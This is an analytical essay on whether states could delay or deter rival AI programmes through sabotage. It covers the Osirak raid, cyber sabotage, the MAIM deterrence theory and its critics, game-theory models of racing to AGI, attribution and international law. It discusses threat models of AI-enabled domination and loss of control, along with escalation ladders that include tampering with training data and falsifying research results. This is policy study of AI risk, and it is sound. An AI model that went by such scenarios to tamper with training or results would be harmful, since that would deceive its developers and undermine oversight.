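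Reiter disagrees, mainly because he thinks the reactor would have contributed little to a bomb. The CIA estimated that it could make about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, while Tamsett assumed 25. An advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so the reactor would have taken between ten weeks and five years to make enough for one, depending on the estimate. French technicians and international inspectors would also probably have noticed the plutonium production, and France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

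The raid may also have made Iraq try harder. Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist from detention and put him back to work on the nuclear programme. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It also went underground, where inspectors couldn't see it. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, likewise finds no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq's programme and thinks it may have sped it up.

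*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which uses newer Iraqi sources, finds that the raid on Osirak set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

This is the most convincing account, because it explains both why Iraq expanded its programme and why it still had no bomb in 1991. It conflicts on one point with Reiter, who writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. But Reiter takes this from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several people who knew the programme have accused of exaggerating.

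Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the raid worked. Reiter notes that Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several bomb-design problems, which they would also have faced with plutonium. The 1991 war then interrupted the programme. The Arms Control Association thinks that Iraq might otherwise have had a weapon by the mid-1990s. It also notes that the coalition's bombing missed much of the secret programme, which inspectors had to dismantle afterwards.

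Other cases suggest a similar middle position. In a comparison of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, peacetime attacks caused modest delays and wartime attacks caused smaller ones. The successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker had the weakest legal case for striking.

Iraq had one large reactor and could not replace it once France declined to rebuild it, whereas the leading AI countries have many data centres and are building more. Iraq could also expand its small nuclear programme many times over, which would be impossible for an AI industry that already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. An AI programme is more likely to resemble Iraq's in becoming more secret after an attack. A government might move AI research to protected military sites, which would make it much harder for outsiders to judge its progress.

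### Cyber sabotage

Cyber sabotage usually causes a shorter delay than destroying chips, because the victim still has its hardware. A destructive software update would probably delay an AI developer by days or weeks if clean backups survived. The much longer delay often attributed to Stuxnet is disputed, and that attack broke machines that Iran had to replace.

Once the victim finds the cause, it can close the flaw that let the attacker in. It will probably also search for similar flaws and isolate its most important systems, which makes the next attack harder. Suppose the first attack delays the programme by 30 days and each discovery halves the delay that the next attack can cause. Even an endless series of attacks would then delay the programme by only 30 + 15 + 7.5 + … = 60 days. These numbers are invented, and some victims learn more slowly. But an attacker who wants to hold back a well-defended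 rival for years will need a steady supply of new methods.

Sabotage that nobody discovers can continue, but it may still delay a developer less than expected. If an attacker secretly wastes 10% of a developer's computing power and the total doubles every 12 months, the developer is about 1.8 months behind where it would have been. At 20%, it is about 3.9 months behind. The developer loses more computing power every year, but the delay doesn't grow, because the wasted share stays the same.

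The delay would grow if the sabotage slowed the rate of improvement, for example by falsifying results, as fast16 was built to do. This could set a developer back longer than losing a data centre would. Such damage is also the hardest kind to estimate, because neither side would know what the researchers would otherwise have discovered, and even the attacker might not be able to tell whether the sabotage had worked.

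## Sabotage as a deterrent between states

A government that expects its rivals to sabotage its AI programme might decide not to race for dominance. This is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory that *Superintelligence Strategy* put forward in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Many people criticised the paper, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to several of them that September.

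### How the argument works

The argument starts from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's view that a country with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable people at every kind of mental work.

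A small lead could quickly become decisive. The authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research on the next generation of AI without human help. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States. But if AI research ran ten times faster, six months of it would equal five years at the old pace.

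Rivals would therefore want to act before the recursion had gone far. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Rivals would also fear that the leading country might lose control of its own system, which would endanger everyone.

Finally, according to the paper, rivals are capable of sabotage. Frontier training needs very large data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs for the race. If every government understands these points, each should expect others to sabotage a bid for dominance, and so none should make one.

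The paper's escalation ladder starts with espionage and covert sabotage, such as using an insider to tamper with training data. If those fail, a state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The authors don't expect this arrangement to stay stable by itself. They want governments to discuss which projects they would attack and what steps they would take first, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, to let others verify what the machines are doing, and to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals panic.

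MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still retaliate and destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to strike first, before its rival finishes building an advanced AI system. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation.

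### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM combines a prediction about what states will do with advice about what they should do. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper doesn't separate the two, and they examine only the prediction. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer. In this reader's version, the prediction is that large AI projects are currently easy to watch and cripple, and that states have reason to do both. The advice is to make sure the projects stay easy to watch and cripple as technology changes.

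Even if the prediction is right, the advice could be bad, because states might repeatedly sabotage each other's projects without deterring each other. Each side might repair the damage, hide its work better and try again. A government that relied on MAIM would also need the other side to understand the threat, believe it and think it could avoid an attack by holding back.

There is little evidence for even the prediction so far. The drone strikes of 2026 show that states will attack data centres during a war, but no public evidence establishes that a state has sabotaged a rival's AI project to stop it gaining a lead. This may only mean that no project has yet frightened a rival enough, or that nobody has detected the sabotage.

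Some critics also doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a rival might steal the leader's model, or protect enough of its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he thinks nuclear powers could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

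If Fearon is right, "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposed MAIM, overstates how much the leading country would gain. But deterrence and war depend on what leaders believe at the time. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of losing a nuclear deterrent could make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

### Whether rivals would see progress in time

A state can only stop a project it knows about. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks this is the biggest weakness of MAIM. Analysts can count data centres in satellite images, and trade records help them estimate how many chips a country has, but neither source reveals a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed far less computing power than they expected.

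Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and that research takes place at many companies and sites. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its secrets too, and the rival can't tell which the agent came to do.

A state that misses a real bid for dominance may lose its independence, while one that mistakes a commercial cloud project for such a bid may start a needless war. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one large project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and that a spy agency correctly identifies 90% of real bids but also raises the alarm over 5% of harmless projects. Among 1,000 projects, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong.

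Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other is about to attack and therefore attacks first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and regular talks would reduce the danger. They also say that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

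They are right that MAIM doesn't create the visibility problem. But MAIM can work only as well as states can see their rivals' progress, and the inspections they recommend don't exist yet. Their point about timing is more helpful, although it rests on forecasts of something nobody has observed.

### Where the red line is

A red line is an action that a state has said it will punish. For nuclear powers, a nuclear attack is an obvious red line because nobody can mistake it for ordinary activity. AI improves in many small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could say which American step had crossed a red line. A country could keep advancing by amounts too small to justify an attack until it had reached superintelligence.

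Hendrycks and Khoja have named one red line, a large fleet of AI systems developing the next generation of AI without people. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. They say American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be.

The absence of such an attack is weak evidence that vague threats work, because rivals may have had other reasons not to cause a national blackout in peacetime. A recursion, in which AI improves itself, is also hard to recognise. AI coding agents already do important engineering work at AI companies, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be an early stage of a recursion. The human share of the work could shrink gradually to zero, with no clear moment when the recursion began. Outsiders would find the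 change especially hard to see, because the same chips would be running in the same buildings.

The red line might also come too late. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a personal view by David Abecassis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international ban on frontier AI development. Yudkowsky wanted the signatories to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. The proposal assumes that outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it before it leads to AI smarter than people.

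Abecassis thinks a recursion may fail this test because it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. If so, states would need an earlier limit to give them time to notice a violation, check it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja consider such speed unlikely, but accept that inspections could support earlier red lines with a wider safety margin. The concession is substantial because an earlier limit would also forbid more valuable and probably harmless work, which makes agreement harder.

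### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A threat of sabotage deters a state only if that state believes its rival would carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt that a rival would. Governments now regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Leaders may not be sure that superintelligence is coming or that it would let a rival dominate them. The victim could also retaliate. America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

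Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They note that intelligence services already spy on foreign AI developers, and that military cyber units need little encouragement to prepare attacks on data centres. This makes it plausible that states will have sabotage plans, but it is much weaker evidence that a president would approve using one against a nuclear power.

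Past cases give some support to the doubters. In 1963 and 1964 the US government considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China could test its first bomb, and decided against it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the main countries in the AI race.

Preventive attack, striking now to avoid facing a stronger rival later, is still a danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include it among the catastrophic risks of racing to AGI, particularly if the leading country can't convince others that it won't use AGI to dominate them. A rational government would weigh the downsides of an attack against the harm it would probably prevent. Strong evidence that the rival was about to gain a decisive lead would make an attack more attractive, as would a good chance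 of stopping it and the lack of a better alternative.

These conditions may rarely occur together. If a rival's project is years from success, there is still time for diplomacy. The threat is more frightening when success is months away, but destroying chips might then cause only a short delay. The best time to attack could therefore be early, when leaders have the least evidence that an attack is necessary.

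In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear that poor intelligence might lead states to attack too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, so disrupting its project is self-defence. That may persuade people who already believe the project would lead to domination, but its owner would probably describe it as medical research, economic growth or defence.

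### What a delay would achieve

Even a believable threat may fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or ignores the threat and suffers an attack. It might as well continue and hope that the attack never comes or doesn't work.

A state that stops developing stronger AI keeps its data centres and can still run its existing models, while one that is attacked may lose the buildings, the chips and the services that depend on them. The threat of attack is therefore strongest against a country that already earns a great deal from AI and weakest against one that built its data centres only for the race to build stronger AI.

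Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing. The rival might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack, or spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused to negotiate and moved its project into a bunker, others would at least learn how determined it was.

This makes MAIM less ambitious but easier to defend, and it changes what sabotage has to accomplish. One attack won't permanently deny a large country superintelligence, because the country can rebuild. In the most detailed public model, even extensive strikes cause a delay of roughly one to five years. A state that wanted to prevent superintelligence by force alone would have to keep attacking. A delay is more valuable if governments use it to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope they will.

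### Why an AI race may lack a second strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after being attacked, known as a second strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses game theory to argue that nothing similar restrains countries racing to AGI.

In Tan's model, two countries each choose when to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains its value, V. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each country D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

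Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower gains nothing from a safe system but suffers as much as the leader from an unsafe one. The disaster term therefore cancels out when a country compares leading with following, and the country prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that I is 1, D is 100 and the system has an 80% chance (π) of being safe. A country would rather lead than follow if V exceeds 1.25. But deployment is better than having no AGI at all only if V exceeds 26.25, which is (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Between these values, each country deploys a system that it expects to do more harm than good, because it expects to be even worse off if the other deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the disaster were twice as harmful, the region would grow, because the upper limit would rise to 51.25 and the lower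 one would stay at 1.25.

In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives as long as its rival also waits, so its payoff is about zero. For a first strike to be worthwhile, the prize must exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. This threshold rises with the cost of the war. If π is only 10%, the prize would have to exceed 910 in the same units.

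Tan's result depends mainly on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. If a safe AGI gave the follower 40% of its value, the threshold for leading would rise from 1.25 to 6.25, and with an equal split neither country would gain anything by going first. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the benefits of AGI. The model also assumes that the disaster hurts both countries equally and that if one waits, the other deploys. Tan contrasts this model with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of winning.

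Tan's model doesn't test MAIM because countries in it can only deploy or wait. A simple way to add sabotage is to assume that whoever deploys first faces a probability q that the other side stops the system before it has any effect, and that the leader incurs the cost I either way. The threshold for leading becomes I/((1 − q)π). It doubles to 2.5 if sabotage works half the time and rises to 12.5 if it works nine times in ten. The size of the disaster still cancels out. In this version, sabotage restrains a country by making the prize less likely, so the strength of the threat depends on how reliable the sabotage is.

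Tan's model also suggests that inspections calm both sides only while neither is close to AGI. Once inspections reveal that one country is about to succeed, the other may rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. Under MAIM, it might attack instead.

### What attribution adds

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act. Investigators compare the attacker's code, servers and methods with those in earlier cases. Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages or reports from agents, but they often can't publish this evidence. Attribution takes time, and the American and British governments didn't publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until almost eight months after the attack.

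A physical attack can be just as hard to attribute. Explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea in September 2022. It was soon clear that this was sabotage, but police made the first arrest almost three years later. Attackers can also plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that made it look North Korean, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make such imitation easier.

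A state that uses sabotage to deter a rival has to choose whether to disguise it. Covert sabotage is safest for the attacker when it looks like an accident, but then the victim replaces the faulty part and carries on, unaware that it has been warned. If the attack is obvious, the victim understands the warning but also has a reason to retaliate and faces political pressure to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't need attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage will be deterred whoever is behind it. This is partly true, since a government might well cancel an expensive project if it thought someone was certain to ruin it. But the government would have to know that sabotage was causing the project's problems, and an unknown attacker can't tell it which activity to stop or promise to end the attacks if it complies.

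Mistaken attribution is also dangerous when several countries have a motive. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Such a country could also sabotage an American project covertly, and the United States might blame China.

A state could reduce the problem by privately telling the victim what it had done and why. Rival governments have sometimes both known about hostile acts and kept them from the public. During the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots fought American ones, and both governments hid this to avoid public pressure for a wider war. But explaining an attack would help the victim fix the weakness that the attack exploited. The message could also leak, and the victim might then feel it had to respond.

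### The law in peacetime

The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, but lets them defend themselves against an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. On this view, a country that suffers a lesser use of force can protest, demand compensation or impose sanctions, but it can't bomb the attacker. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force.

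Sabotage can be illegal without being a use of force. International law bars states from coercing each other over matters each is free to decide, which normally include technology policy. France and many other countries also think a harmful cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty, while Britain doesn't accept sovereignty as a separate rule for cyber operations. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure by cyber means in peacetime, though governments differ on whether data centres are critical infrastructure.

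The table applies these rules to the escalation ladder. The law is unsettled for the steps in the middle.

| Step | Would the victim notice? | Likely legal position in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Often not | No general ban, but some methods may violate sovereignty |
| Covert sabotage | Perhaps never | Usually unlawful, and a use of force if it destroys equipment |
| Open cyberattack on power or cooling | Yes, but perhaps not who did it | A use of force if it causes physical damage, and possibly an armed attack |
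| Bombing a data centre | Yes | A use of force and almost certainly an armed attack |
| Wider hostilities | Yes | Unlawful except in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's approval |

Stuxnet is near the threshold for an armed attack. The Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, classes Stuxnet as a use of force, but only some of the experts considered it an armed attack.

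A state that sabotaged an AI project would struggle to justify it under international law. The law permits countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that put pressure on a wrongdoer, but only in response to an earlier violation, and no treaty forbids building superintelligence. Some governments accept self-defence against an attack that hasn't started, but generally only if the attack is imminent. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and a training run is even further from an armed attack than a reactor that might one day produce material for a bomb.

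Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and they expect international norms to adapt once governments understand the danger. Norms may change as they expect, but their claim has little support in current law.

The threat alone may also be illegal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that a threat of force is unlawful if the force itself would be. A nuclear power can present its threat as self-defence because it would be responding to an attack, but a government that threatened to bomb any data centre running a recursion couldn't easily do so. MAIM is more stable when states declare their red lines openly, but open declarations also make its legal problem worse.

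States often break these rules, and no court punished anyone for Stuxnet. The law still affects deterrence, because allies are less likely to support an illegal attack and the victim finds it easier to justify a response. A treaty limiting dangerous AI development would help by making it unlawful to exceed its limits and setting out how the other parties could respond. Even then, they would probably need the Security Council's approval to bomb a data centre legally.

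### Whether better security makes the rivalry safer

MAIM only works if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, so its supporters have mixed feelings about security. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other groups from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. Probably no one could design security this precisely, because a criminal group could also find and exploit a weakness left open for a foreign state.

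If a state can no longer use cyber sabotage, it may give up or it may use force. An example with invented numbers shows how either could happen. Suppose a government would suffer a loss of 100 if its rival gained dominance. A cyberattack has a 50% chance of preventing this and brings a loss of 5, including from the likely retaliation. A missile strike has an 80% chance and brings a loss of 40. If the government thinks the rival will otherwise gain dominance with probability p, the expected value of the cyberattack is 50p − 5 and that of the missile strike is 80p − 40.

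The cyberattack is worthwhile once p exceeds 10%. The missile strike becomes worthwhile at 50%, but the cyberattack is always the better choice. If the rival improves its security and cuts the chance of a successful cyberattack to 5%, the cyberattack is never worthwhile. Better security then prevents an attack by a government that puts p between 10% and 50%, but a government that puts p above 50% commits an act of war by launching missiles instead of a cyberattack.

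On these figures, security makes the rivalry safer until one side is badly frightened, and more dangerous after that. This is a good reason to improve it early. A developer that suddenly moved its main project into a bunker during a crisis would seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. Gradual improvement over years, begun before anyone was close to superintelligence, would be less alarming.

Protections against sabotage differ in how they affect rivals. Secrecy hides a project's progress, which makes false alarms more likely. Checks on code and training data block covert sabotage without hiding how many chips a developer has. Backups and spare power equipment let the developer recover from an attack, and they reveal nothing about its research. A government worried about stability could therefore start with backups, spare equipment and integrity checks, and give rivals some way to see what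 its largest data centres are doing.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a much tougher alternative to MAIM, in which the United States would heavily protect its AI projects, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. This would keep a decisive American victory possible. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed red lines. It would be most dangerous if China also expected an American victory, since China would then have a strong reason to attack before the protection was complete.

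In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a defensive approach of making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favours resilience, mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war.

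Unlike making threats, building resilience doesn't require a country to know how far its rival's AI has advanced. Resilience also protects against accidents, criminals and arson. Its weakness is that an AI industry able to survive any attack could also survive one meant to stop a real bid for dominance. A rival that feared such a bid would need some other reassurance, such as inspections or a credible promise to share the benefits.

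In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues questioned whether the United States should be racing at all. They argued that China did not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first, and that American efforts to win could persuade it to try. Threats of sabotage, or an actual attack, could have the same effect.

Barnett and Scher don't think states should rely on mutual threats for long. They think the risk of war is high and prefer an international agreement that would let governments halt dangerous AI development together. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to verified agreements, and argue that states will accept inspections only if they have a strong reason to. The two pairs disagree mainly about whether governments need the threat of sabotage to make them negotiate.
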